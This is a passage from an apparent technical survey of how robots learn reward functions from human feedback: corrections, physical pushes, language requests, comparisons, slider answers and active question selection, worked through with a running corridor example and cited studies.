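The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the feedback type, because the demonstration method, a form of maximum margin planning, also used a different training procedure. But Jain and colleagues chose one of that method's settings with hindsight, which should have helped it.

In a separate study, five students trained the Baxter on ten tasks each. On average, each task took them about three choices from the list, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes. They relied more on corrections by hand for difficult tasks. After about five pieces of feedback, they rated the robot's trajectories above those of a system that had learned directly from the experts' ratings. But that system could not adapt to the students, two of whom seem to have disagreed with the experts about what makes a good trajectory. The study shows that the method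 is practical, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for other people, because so few students took part and they judged their own results.

### From a push to a whole trajectory

The most natural way to correct a robot arm is often to push it while it moves. But a push is only a force at one moment, and the improvement inequality compares two whole trajectories. Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing.

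In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) let the push change the robot's planned path as well. The next stretch of the path bends, then rejoins the original path after a fixed time. They require the forces to be continuous where the bend starts and ends, so that the person feels no sudden jump. The robot learns nothing about the reward, so a second obstacle further along would need another push.

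Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used the bent path as evidence about the reward, extending work that Bajcsy and colleagues had published in 2017. They calculate the path that the person presumably wants as

ξ_improved = ξ_R + μM⁻¹U

U lists the person's force at every moment and is zero except at the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far the path moves, and the matrix M sets how the movement spreads along it. Losey and colleagues choose an M that links each point to the points before and after it, while the start and the goal stay fixed. Without this link, only the pushed point would move, leaving a spike in the path. Suppose there are five points between the start and the goal, and a push moves the middle one by 3 cm. The points next to it then move by 2 cm, and the outermost two by 1 cm.

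The robot treats the bent path as better than its own and adds a multiple of the feature difference to its weights. It then plans the rest of its movement with the new weights. Losey and colleagues derive this update from a Boltzmann model of the person, which they simplify until a robot can compute the update in real time. The update is again the preference perceptron, with an adjustable step size.

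This method makes a bigger assumption than ordinary improvement feedback. Someone who edits a trajectory on a screen can see both versions, but someone who pushes a robot's arm touches it at one point and never sees the whole path the robot infers from the push. If that path takes the arm closer to something else they care about, the inequality can be false even though the push was sensible.

In a study with ten participants, a robot arm with seven joints carried a cup and had to learn to keep it upright, to carry it close to the table or to avoid a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that only gave way to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had told participants what the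 robot should do, so the study did not test whether it could learn aims that participants chose themselves.

People also change features by accident. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may tilt it, and the robot will infer that they prefer it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. Twelve participants compared this rule with the original. When the robot's weights for both height and tilt were wrong, the new rule gave more accurate final weights. When only the weight for height was wrong, the new rule disturbed the weight for tilt less but learned the weight for height less accurately. In both cases, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction.

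This rule would not work as a constraint in the corridor. The change from A to D affects clearance more than speed, so the robot would ignore the lost speed and conclude only that more clearance is better. That is true at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so the feasible set would not shrink. The original inequality narrows the set because the person accepted a loss of speed in exchange for clearance. The robot should ignore that loss if it was accidental, but a deliberate loss is the most useful part of the correction.

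A single push can also make the robot's motion worse before it improves. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* considers robot arms that must carry a bag past cabinets without squashing it.

A person may have to push one robot arm before the other, and the bag may be handled worse in between. The first push would then give a false inequality, even though the full sequence of corrections is an improvement. This 2021 paper therefore has the robot learn from the whole sequence.

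### Asking for an improvement in words

Instead of pushing the robot, the person in the corridor could say "stay further from me". This doesn't give the robot an improved trajectory, so it has to work out what the words mean. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) uses a fixed rule to interpret such requests. When a simulated teacher told a small robot car to avoid doors, the rule penalised every one of the car's 64 possible moves that kept no further from doors than the move the car had chosen. A rule like this works only for objects and properties the programmers already listed.

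In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to connect sentences with changes in trajectory. Each training example had two trajectories and a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move closer to the cube". One neural network turned trajectories into vectors, and a language model did the same for sentences. Training adjusted both until the vector for a sentence pointed in the same direction as the difference between the two trajectories' vectors. The robot can then add the vector for a request to the vector for its own trajectory to get the vector for an imagined trajectory with the requested change.

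Yang and colleagues draw two conclusions from each request. The imagined trajectory is better than the one the robot showed, and it is also better than the trajectories that other requests would have produced. If the reward is linear in these vectors, with ψ for the request and ψ′ for any other request, the conclusions are

w · ψ ≥ 0 and w · ψ ≥ w · ψ′

In the corridor example, the constraint depends heavily on which other requests the person could have made. Suppose the robot shows A, and "stay further from me" means one more unit of clearance at the same speed. The first inequality becomes sin t ≥ 0, which rules out nothing, because the imagined trajectory gains clearance without losing speed. If the person could instead have asked for one more unit of speed, the second inequality becomes sin t ≥ cos t, so t must be at least 45 degrees.

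That conclusion can be wrong. If the true angle were 40 degrees, speed would count for slightly more than clearance, but B would still be the best trajectory. A person who saw A would still ask for more clearance, since A is already faster than they want. People ask for what is missing, which may not be what they value most per unit. Yang and colleagues use probabilities instead of strict constraints, so this mistake would distort their estimate but not permanently exclude the true reward. Their simulated people also considered how far each feature was from its ideal value, and the method still learned faster from these requests than from comparisons.

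In a study with ten people, a robot arm had to take a spoon from a wall while avoiding a pan on a stove. Each person taught it both by typing requests and by choosing between pairs of trajectories. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average, and each answer took 11.3% less time, even including the typing. Nine of the ten found language time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons, although more people called comparisons convenient. The robot could respond only to requests about objects in its training data, and it sometimes misinterpreted them. In the two simulated environments, the vector for a sentence pointed the wrong way in about one test case in six.

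Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the method so that the robot shows the trajectory on which feedback should provide the most information about the reward. In a new study with ten people, this raised ratings by 8.31% on average compared with showing trajectories at random. Hirota and colleagues also tested a simpler robot that carried out each request and then discarded it. Its trajectories improved at first, but it could keep cycling between several good ones without reaching the best. The robot that learned a reward avoided this because it used all the earlier requests.

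Words can also reveal that the robot's list of features is incomplete. In *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017), a person improves the learner's suggestion, such as a travel plan, and the learner sometimes asks them to explain the change. An answer like "I prefer indoor activities during winter" becomes a new feature with its own weight. The learner asks when no weight vector satisfies all the improvements so far, which it treats as a sign that a feature is missing. A mistaken improvement can also rule out every weight vector, and a new feature would not necessarily fix that, so the learner could end up asking for an explanation every time. This did not happen in the paper's experiments, which used simulated people.

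## Comparisons and the choice of which question to ask

After the person changed A to D, the corridor robot could conclude that t lies between 18.4 and 90 degrees. Any of D, B and C could still be the best trajectory. The robot could wait for another correction, or it could show the person two trajectories and ask which they prefer. Answering takes less effort than altering a trajectory, and the robot can choose which trajectories to ask about.

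### What an answer removes

A comparison splits the feasible set at the angle where the two trajectories tie, and the robot keeps the side consistent with the person's answer. The table lists the six questions the corridor robot could ask, with the faster trajectory first in each. The angles below the tie remain if the person picks the faster trajectory, and those above it remain if they pick the slower one.

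| Question | Tie | Width left if they pick the faster | Width left if they pick the slower | Removed whatever the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 18.4° | 0° | 71.6° | 0° |
| A or B | 26.6° | 8.1° | 63.4° | 8.1° |
| D or B | 32.5° | 14.0° | 57.5° | 14.0° |
| A or C | 45.0° | 26.6° | 45.0° | 26.6° |
| D or C | 52.1° | 33.7° | 37.9° | 33.7° |
| B or C | 63.4° | 45.0° | 26.6° | 26.6° |

Suppose the robot asks the person to choose between B and C. The person picks B, which lowers the top of the range from 90 to 63.4 degrees. The robot then asks about D and B, the person picks B again, and the bottom rises from 18.4 to 32.5 degrees. B scores highest at every remaining angle, so the robot will choose correctly whichever remaining reward it uses. These two easy answers leave the same range as a full demonstration of B would.

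The question "A or D" would have been useless. D already scores at least as high as A at every angle from 18.4 to 90 degrees, so the answer "D" rules out no angles. After the two comparisons, "A or B" is just as useless, because no remaining reward allows the answer "A". Getting that answer would mean that the person or the robot had made a mistake somewhere.

### Removing the most volume

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot construct the question that would remove the most volume from the set of possible rewards. In simulated driving, their method learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them.

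With hard constraints, a cautious version of this rule assumes the worst answer to each question. Each question has two possible answers, and each answer would leave a different set. The robot asks the question for which the larger of these two sets is smallest. Jeon and colleagues chose comparisons this way in an experiment described below. In the corridor, the robot first asks "D or C", which removes at least 33.7 degrees. The person picks D, leaving 18.4 to 52.1 degrees. The best next question is "D or B", and the answer B leaves 32.5 to 52.1. This sequence also takes two questions and leaves a range 11 degrees narrower than the earlier sequence did, although the robot does the same thing in this corridor either way.

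The cut depends on the direction of the feature difference but not its size. B has features (3, 2), and a near-copy of it could have features (3.027, 1.979). Their difference has the same direction as the difference between D and C but is a hundredth of the size, so they also tie at 52.1 degrees. Judged by the cut alone, asking about them is as good as asking "D or C". But at β = 1 the person picks the better of the two with probability 0.501, so the robot would be cutting its feasible set almost at random.

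Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot whose only information about someone's preferred speed is that it lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether they would rather have 4.9 or 5.1 would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could answer.

They also proved that, in the probabilistic version of volume removal, no two-option question scores higher on average than one whose options are identical, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. The score, or "volume removed", is how far the total probability falls in the Bayesian update before the robot rescales it. If the options are identical, every reward gives each answer a probability of one half, so the total falls by half. With β at 1 and all angles from 18.4 to 90 equally likely, "D or C" scores 0.499 and "B or B" scores 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues concluded that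 the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck before it finds one with identical options.

A robot that uses hard constraints avoids asking a person to compare an option with itself, because the resulting constraint, r(B) ≥ r(B), holds for every reward function and so rules none out. This doesn't stop it from asking about two options that are nearly identical.

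### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. They write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average over rewards of H(answer | reward)

H is *entropy*, measured in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would hesitate even though they know their own preferences. A good question therefore has an answer that the person knows but the robot doesn't. A question with two identical options scores zero, the lowest possible value, because both terms equal 1.

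If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero and the best question would again be the one that splits the feasible set most evenly. In the corridor, "D or C" would give 0.998 bits of information and "A or C" would give 0.95. With β at 1, "A or C" gives more, about 0.25 bits compared with about 0.19 for "D or C". A and C differ more in their features than D and C do, so the person would answer more reliably for most of the feasible rewards, which makes up for the less even split.

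But the robot can only judge how easy a question is on average across the rewards it still considers possible. Under the true reward, A and C both score 2.83, so "A or C" is the hardest question it could ask this person.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn rewards, and learning was faster with information gain in all of them. They then tested 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In driving and tossing, they also compared the final results and preferred the trajectory learned from those questions. However, the participants had first ranked the features by importance to help them answer consistently, and people without that preparation might make more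 mistakes.

Letting people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers in the simulations. This option should matter even more when the robot treats answers as hard constraints, because someone forced to choose between two trajectories they cannot tell apart may give a false inequality.

Another way to make questions easier is to change mainly one feature at a time, which Bıyık and colleagues encouraged by giving such questions a lower cost. In the corridor, though, a question about clearance alone would rule out no reward functions, just like a correction that the robot reads as a change in clearance alone.

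### When to stop asking

Each question takes up someone's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop exactly when every question's information gain is smaller than its penalty. Later questions cannot make up for the loss from asking such a question, because several answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone.

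This rule counts all information about the reward, including information that doesn't affect what the robot does. For example, after the person has preferred B to C and to D, asking "A or C" would still provide 0.97 bits if the person never erred, even though the robot would already choose B under every remaining reward.

A rule based on regret would stop there. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes one called *max regret*, which shows the person two trajectories that are each the best under some plausible reward. It picks the pair for which mistaking one reward for the other would cause the most regret. In the corridor, this rule selects "D or C", then "D or B". After that, there is no pair left to show, because no trajectory other than B is still the best under any feasible reward.

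Wilde and colleagues compared max regret with information gain in simulated driving with ten features, using a type of answer described below. After 20 questions, they measured how well the learned weights lined up with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Information gain reached 0.86 and max regret 0.76, but both led to trajectories that earned essentially all the available reward. Information gain's extra accuracy might still be useful on roads where the two sets of learned weights lead to different choices.

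### Cutting through the centre

So far the robot has chosen among trajectories it could actually take. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* lets it invent both options, as people do when they ask each other "would you rather" questions. The robot can then place its cut wherever it likes, and the search for the weights becomes a standard problem in optimisation. *Cutting-plane methods* solve it in three repeated steps:

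1. Find a point near the centre of the feasible region.
2. Choose a feature difference at right angles to that point, and show the person two trajectories that differ in this way.
3. Keep the half-space that agrees with the answer.

For the corridor robot, the centre of the range from 18.4 to 90 degrees is 54.2 degrees. The matching question is whether the person would give up one unit of speed for 0.72 of clearance. Under the true reward they would not, so the top of the range falls to 54.2. Each such question halves the range, so seven would narrow it to less than one degree.

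With more features, "centre" can mean several things. The *analytic centre* is the point whose distances to all the boundaries have the largest product. The *volumetric centre* takes more account of the region's volume and removes more of it with each question, so the framework recommends it when answers are very expensive. With either centre, the number of questions is

O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε

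Here n is the number of features, R is the radius of the region the search starts with, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The O means that the number of questions grows no faster than n log κ, apart from a constant factor. Because of the logarithm, halving the tolerated error adds only a fixed number of questions, roughly in proportion to n.

No other way of choosing comparisons could do much better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that one comparison provides at most one bit. Telling apart N small patches of the sphere of weights therefore takes at least log₂ N answers. The number of patches of width ε grows roughly as (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹, so the minimum number of answers grows roughly as (n − 1) log (1/ε).

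This count assumes that every answer is correct, which becomes less likely as the search goes on. When the corridor range is one degree wide, a cut through its middle is at most half a degree from the true angle. If the two options are as different as A and C, their true scores differ by at most 0.04, so at β = 1 the person picks the better one with probability at most 0.51. The framework allows the robot to enlarge the difference between the options until it is meaningful to the person. But raising that probability to 0.9 would require options that differ by about 250 units, in a corridor where the top speed is 4. The framework includes no model of mistaken answers and reports no experiments, so it is unknown how far people could follow such a search.

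The paper counts it as an advantage that the constraints never conflict. Each cut passes through the inside of the feasible region, so some rewards remain whichever answer the person gives. But this means that when a question narrows the set efficiently, the robot can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A redundant question such as "A or B" would sometimes let it catch the mistake.

The geometry also requires a linear reward. If the reward is a neural network, the feasible set is no longer a cone, and the robot has to estimate information gain from a sample of networks that fit the answers so far. Drawing such a sample is hard because a network has so many parameters. Zhou and Biyik make it manageable by varying the parameters along only a few directions and updating a probability distribution over those variations after each answer. On standard simulated control tasks, their method ran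 much faster than four other ways of tracking uncertainty about the network. It never needed more questions than they did, and sometimes needed fewer.

### Asking how much better

"B rather than D" does not reveal whether the person cares a lot or hardly at all. In *scale feedback*, which Wilde and colleagues proposed, the person answers by moving a slider. Its position ψ runs from −1, a strong preference for the second trajectory, through 0 for no preference, to 1 for a strong preference for the first. Someone who makes no errors sets it to

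ψ = [r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)] / αδ

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of δ at which the person pushes the slider all the way. If the slider is at one end, the robot learns that the difference is at least αδ, which is a stronger inequality than a plain choice gives. Anywhere else, it learns an equation.

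In the corridor, the largest true difference is 0.71, between B and either A or C, and B beats D by 0.28. A person with α = 1 would therefore set the slider to 0.4 in favour of B. If the robot has already learned that B beats C, its range runs from 18.4 to 63.4 degrees. A plain choice of B over D would narrow that range to between 32.5 and 63.4 degrees, while the slider answer would narrow it to the true angle of 45 degrees.

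This precision depends on knowing how the person uses the slider. If the robot doesn't know α, the same answer leaves every angle from 32.5 to 45 degrees, which is less than half the range that a plain choice leaves. If α is really 0.5, the person will set the slider to 0.8, and a robot that assumes α is 1 will find no angle that fits. Wilde and colleagues therefore learn α along with the weights. They also prove that, without errors, the feasible set from slider answers always lies inside the set from plain choices about the same trajectories.

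People make errors with sliders, and an error is far more likely to make an equation false than an inequality. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider's error to 0.35, on a scale 2 units long. With errors that large, the person in the corridor would put the slider on the correct side, which is all a plain choice requires, about 87% of the time. They would put it within 0.05 of the right position only about 11% of the time. Wilde and colleagues avoid this problem by using probabilities instead of hard constraints.

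In their driving simulation, the slider worked better than a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal", regardless of how the robot selected its questions. For example, when the robot selected questions by information gain, the match between learned and true weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice.

The evidence from people is more mixed. In two online studies, 18 and 14 participants gave feedback on how a robot should serve a drink. Rewards learned from sliders predicted each person's later slider answers better than rewards learned from plain choices. But participants did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher, and they found plain choices slightly easier. Sliders seem to provide more information about the weights, but there is no clear evidence yet that they improve the robot's behavior.

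### Hundreds of questions in a harder simulation

All these rules work only if the robot can work out the features of both options before it asks. An assistive robot such as an exoskeleton often can't, because the wearer may care about something like their own effort, which nobody can measure until the wearer has tried the new setting. Each question then requires a physical trial.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated this situation. Their robot simultaneously learned how its settings affected the person and which of those effects the person preferred. After each trial, the simulated person compared the new setting with the previous one. In the main test, the reward was a nonlinear function of eight outcomes, the answers were noisy, and the person gradually adapted to the robot.

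Park and Collins counted how many questions the robot needed before it mispredicted only 10% of preferences between new pairs of outcomes:

| How the robot chose its questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Mutual information (another name for information gain) | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

Their own rule, *boundary lookahead*, first picks out a group of settings for which the person's preference is still uncertain. For each setting it might try next, it simulates the possible results, updates both models, and calculates how much the uncertainty about the whole group would fall. It therefore favors questions that also help with other comparisons. It needs 545 fewer questions than random choice, which saves about 18 hours of someone's time at two minutes per trial.

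The remaining 413 questions would still take nearly 14 hours, which few people would put up with. Much of that time goes toward getting close calls right, because the test deliberately included many pairs with nearly equal rewards. On pairs whose rewards differed at least moderately, boundary lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions. A robot that only has to avoid clear mistakes may therefore need far fewer questions.

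Choosing questions by information gain also became less useful as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favored questions about parts of the outcome space where the robot's candidate rewards disagreed only because it had little data. A linear reward never reached the 10% target in their simulation because it could not represent what the simulated people wanted, a problem that better questions could not have fixed. They have not yet tried any of this with people.

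### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues point out that it can make this choice using the same information gain measure, because their model treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set. The robot calculates the expected information gain from each kind, such as a demonstration or a comparison, and can subtract a penalty for using that kind. It then requests the kind with the highest result.

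The researchers tested this on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, where the reward depended on how much red, green and blue a route crossed. The robot learned on four grids, and the researchers measured its regret on the other four. In each of ten rounds, it could ask for a demonstration between two points or a comparison of two routes. Each answer was a hard constraint that shrank the feasible set, and the robot asked for whichever kind of feedback was expected to leave the smaller set. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

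Demonstrations ruled out many possible reward functions at first and then almost none. Comparisons ruled them out more slowly but eventually eliminated more. A robot that could use both asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. It achieved lower regret than a robot that used only demonstrations, and did so in fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons. The selection rule somewhat favoured demonstrations, because it scored a comparison by its worst possible answer but a demonstration by its average result.

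In the corridor, a second demonstration of B would add no information, because it would only repeat the inequalities from the first. Those inequalities leave open whether D or C is better, which a comparison between the two would settle. If the person prefers D, the top of the range falls from 63.4 to 52.1 degrees.

The result supports a procedure that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had already chosen by hand in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They noted that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and that comparisons are a very slow way to learn a complicated reward, so they started with demonstrations and then refined the reward with comparisons.

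### Does the ranking hold with unlimited feedback?

Larian and colleagues found that a simulated teacher limited to five pieces of feedback got the most out of demonstrations. When they removed the limit, making every possible comparison available, comparisons left the smallest feasible set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

Larian and colleagues also varied the feedback limit from 1 to 20 in a small grid with two features. A single demonstration left only a small fraction of the possible weights. Comparisons ruled out far fewer weights at first, but came close to demonstrations after about 15. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier because new ones imposed similar constraints. Demonstrations still ruled out the most weights at 20, although the paper describes comparisons as overtaking them as the number grows.

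Larian and colleagues drew those comparisons at random, though. Jeon and colleagues' robot chose its own, and within ten rounds it gained more from them than from demonstrations. The two experiments used different grids, so they don't prove that choosing the questions made the difference, but it probably helped. In another of Larian and colleagues' tests, where a robot had to avoid lava, even emergency stops did better than random comparisons. Two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, while the stops came just before the robot would have entered it. The ranking also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, even if the demonstration takes someone ten times as long.

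Part of the result for unlimited feedback follows from the definitions. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, so a robot with every possible comparison has every inequality that the other kinds of feedback could provide. Its feasible set is therefore never larger than the set it would have with another kind of feedback.

Larian and colleagues go further and state that the set is strictly smaller. This needs an extra assumption, given in an appendix, that for each other kind of feedback, at least one comparison rules out rewards that feedback of that kind leaves in place. The assumption is nearly the conclusion, so the useful question is when it holds. They list conditions that guarantee it.

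Comparisons can narrow the set of possible rewards further than demonstrations only if there are two trajectories, neither of them the best, whose order the demonstrations do not already settle. In the corridor, D and C are such a pair. All possible demonstrations leave the range from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees, while all possible comparisons reduce it to 32.5 to 52.1 degrees.

The condition is more demanding for corrections. A correction changes a trajectory into another with the same starting state, so the task must have at least two starting states, and some comparison between trajectories from different starts must add new information. The corridor has only one starting state, so the strict claim fails there. If the robot showed every trajectory and the person could change it into any better one, the corrections would include D over C and would leave the same 32.5 to 52.1 degrees as the comparisons.

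Suppose the robot could also start from a side door, where its only trajectory, E, has a speed of 2.2 and a clearance of 2.9. No correction involves E, because no other trajectory starts there. But a person who compares E with B will prefer E, which implies that t is at least 41.6 degrees and removes another 9 degrees from the range. The robot can get this information only by asking people to compare runs that start in different places, even though it may never choose its own starting place.

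## A robot arm taught by three kinds of feedback

The corridor robot balances two features, so a single angle describes each reward it considers. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues work through a larger case, in which a simulated robot arm has to balance three features. The arm learns first from a reward function that a designer writes, then from an improvement, and finally from a comparison.

### The arm and its candidate rewards

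In each of four environments, the arm must move from a start position to a goal position near a person and a table. Two are training environments, where the designer checks the written reward, and the other two are test environments.

Each feature is a sum over the arm positions in a trajectory:

- E adds up the squared distances between each position and the next, measured in the arm's joint angles.
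- T adds up 1 − exp(−h), where h is the distance of the robot's hand from the table top.
- H adds up 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance of the hand from the person.

The exponentials make distance matter most at close range. The distance term is 0.63 when the hand is one unit from the person, 0.98 at two units, and almost 1 at three, so moving from two units to three adds almost nothing.

Jeon and colleagues model the person as a straight line along either the body or an arm. When the line follows the body, the height of the robot's hand doesn't affect its distance from the person, so a hand directly above the person's head is at distance zero. Both distances, T and H, are measured only from the hand, so the robot's elbow could brush against the person without changing either.

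No weight can be negative, so the candidate weight vectors lie on one eighth of a sphere. Jeon and colleagues cover it with 1,371 points, roughly two degrees apart. For each point, a motion planner then searches for good trajectories. Such planners can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so "the best trajectory" for a weight vector means the best one the planner found.

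### Which way the features point

According to the caption of the study's main figure, the arm should move efficiently and keep its distance from both the person and the table. The printed formulas instead minimize the weighted sum of the features, so each weight vector is assigned the trajectory with the lowest sum.

| Printed feature | Effect of making it small | Does this fit the description? |
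|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (E) | The arm moves less | Yes |
| Distance to table (T) | The hand stays near the table | Not the caption, but it fits the account of the feedback |
| Distance to human (H) | The hand moves towards the person | No |

Choosing the highest sum instead would keep the hand away from the person, but it would also make the arm move as wastefully as possible. A separate problem is that the inequalities require the preferred trajectory to have the higher sum, which is right for a reward but backwards for a cost. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) reprints the study and corrects a wrong word in the caption, but leaves the features and inequalities unchanged.

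Both problems disappear if the weighted sum is a reward, with higher scores better, and the features have these signs:

r(ξ) = −w₁E(ξ) − w₂T(ξ) + w₃H(ξ)

The formulas below use this convention, with the signed features φ(ξ) = (−E, −T, H). The reward is now higher when the arm moves less, stays near the table and keeps away from the person, and the printed inequalities have the correct direction.

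The sign of H is clear from the stated aim, but the sign of T is a matter of judgement. Jeon and colleagues describe a bad trajectory that gave up efficiency for "proximity to the table", which makes sense only if some reward functions give more reward for being near it. Losey and colleagues used a similar task that supports this reading. They asked people to push a robot's cup down towards the table because it might break if it slipped from a greater height. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, also gave an arm a plain distance feature for the table, but used features based on closeness for the person. The mistake with H may therefore be in the printed formula and not in the simulation.

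### A proxy reward read as a constraint

A *proxy reward* is a reward function that a designer writes and trusts only in the environments where they checked it. Jeon and colleagues treat it as evidence about the true reward, following *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

Suppose a designer sets the corridor robot's angle to 50 degrees and approves when it chooses B. Any angle from 32.5 to 63.4 degrees would have led to the same choice, so the robot keeps that whole range. A demonstration of B would leave the same range.

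In the case study, the designer gives all three features a weight of 0.55. This vector is slightly shorter than one unit, but only its direction matters. In both training environments, the arm follows the same trajectories as it would under the true weights w*. Jeon and colleagues then define the feasible set as

F_proxy = {w : w* · φ(ξ_w) ≥ w* · φ(ξ_v) for every v in Θ, in both training environments}

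Here Θ contains the 1,371 candidates, and ξ_w is the best trajectory for the weights w. A weight vector stays in the set if the trajectories it produces are also the best ones under the true weights w*. The robot cannot check this because it does not have w*.

The paper's general constraint for proxy rewards offers a way out. If p is the proxy, the robot can compute

F_proxy = {w : w · φ(ξ_p) ≥ w · φ(ξ_v) for every v in Θ, in both training environments}

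A weight vector now stays in the feasible set if it scores the proxy's trajectories at least as high as any other candidate's trajectories. The robot knows p and can plan for every v, so it can check this without knowing w*. Ratner and colleagues use a simpler definition that also doesn't require w*, in which the feasible set contains every reward whose best trajectory matches the desired one to within a chosen tolerance.

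With zero tolerance, all three definitions give the same set in the case study because the best trajectory is always unique, as Jeon and colleagues report. The sets would differ if trajectories tied for best. For example, if the corridor's true angle were 32.5 degrees, D and B would both be best, and the printed definition would keep every angle from 18.4 to 63.4 degrees. A robot that saw its proxy lead to B would keep only those from 32.5 degrees up.

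The computable version assumes the designer is right that the proxy works. It also needs a choice set, the proxies the designer could have written, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the robot knows. The case study allows all 1,371 proxies. A real designer might try four settings and keep the first acceptable one, which gives little information about the other 1,367.

The proxy rules out many weight vectors but leaves a fairly large set. In the test environments, some of the remaining vectors produce the correct trajectory, while others bring the hand too close to the person or the table. This difference does not appear in the training environments, where all these vectors produce the same behavior.

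Designing one proxy that works in both environments is also harder than designing one for each. Ratner and colleagues had 60 people set four sliders for a simulated arm, once for all the environments together and once for each environment separately. Setting them separately took less time and led to lower regret in new environments. For a robot that uses constraints, separate proxies give the same feasible set as a shared one, as long as each produces the right trajectory in its own environment, because the inequalities depend on the proxies only through their trajectories.

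Ratner and colleagues also tested whether the size of the feasible set matters by having 80 people design rewards for grid worlds. When fewer rewards produced the desired route, people took longer to find one, but the rewards they found had lower regret in new grids. This supports the main idea of the case study, that a smaller feasible set makes good behaviour elsewhere more likely.

### The improvement and the comparison

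Next, the robot shows a trajectory ξ_R that moves inefficiently in order to stay close to the table. The person changes it into one that is more efficient and puts less emphasis on the table. The new feasible set is

F_improvement = {w in F_proxy : w · φ(ξ_improved) ≥ w · φ(ξ_R)}

In words, the robot keeps the weights from the first stage that score the new trajectory at least as high as the old one.

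The paper gives no feature values, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the new trajectory gains 1 on efficiency, loses 0.5 on closeness to the table and stays equally far from the person. The inequality becomes w₁ ≥ 0.5w₂, which by itself would remove about 30% of the original patch of weights. If the arm were instead supposed to keep away from the table, the new trajectory would be better on both features. Every candidate would already give it a higher reward, so the set would not shrink.

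In the case study, the improvement removes one bad trajectory from the first test environment, the one that gave up a lot of efficiency to stay near the table. Other bad trajectories remain, so the robot shows the person two trajectories, orange and grey, and asks which is better. The person picks orange, which again favours efficiency over the table:

F_comparison = {w in F_improvement : w · φ(ξ_orange) ≥ w · φ(ξ_grey)}

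The robot keeps the weights that also score orange at least as high as grey, which leaves a very small set. In all four environments, every weight vector in this set leads to a trajectory with the same features as the trajectory from the true weights, so the regret is zero whichever vector the robot uses. The vectors still differ, and they might lead to trajectories with different features in a fifth environment.

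Jeon and colleagues do not explain how this feedback removes the trajectories that pass too close to the person. They describe both the improvement and the comparison as trading efficiency against the table, which limits w₂ relative to w₁ but does not constrain w₃. Without the feature values, readers can't tell whether the trajectories also differed in their distance from the person, or whether the weights that brought the hand too close to the person were the same ones that valued the table too much.

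### When the person chooses the kind of feedback

The robot in the case study asks for each kind of feedback, so it can add each new inequality to the earlier ones. If the person decides which kind to give, that decision is evidence too, and it can be read as the constraint that the outcome of the chosen kind scores at least as high as that of any other kind the person could have used.

Jeon and colleagues tested the probabilistic version of this idea in a simulated grid with lava, where a person could correct the robot's route or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that considered why the person had switched it off instead of correcting it became more certain that lava was bad. Across the layouts, this inference lowered regret in new environments, and it helped more when people chose the type of feedback more reliably.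 But when the simulated person chose the type at random, a robot that still made the inference had high regret.

### From an illustration to a test

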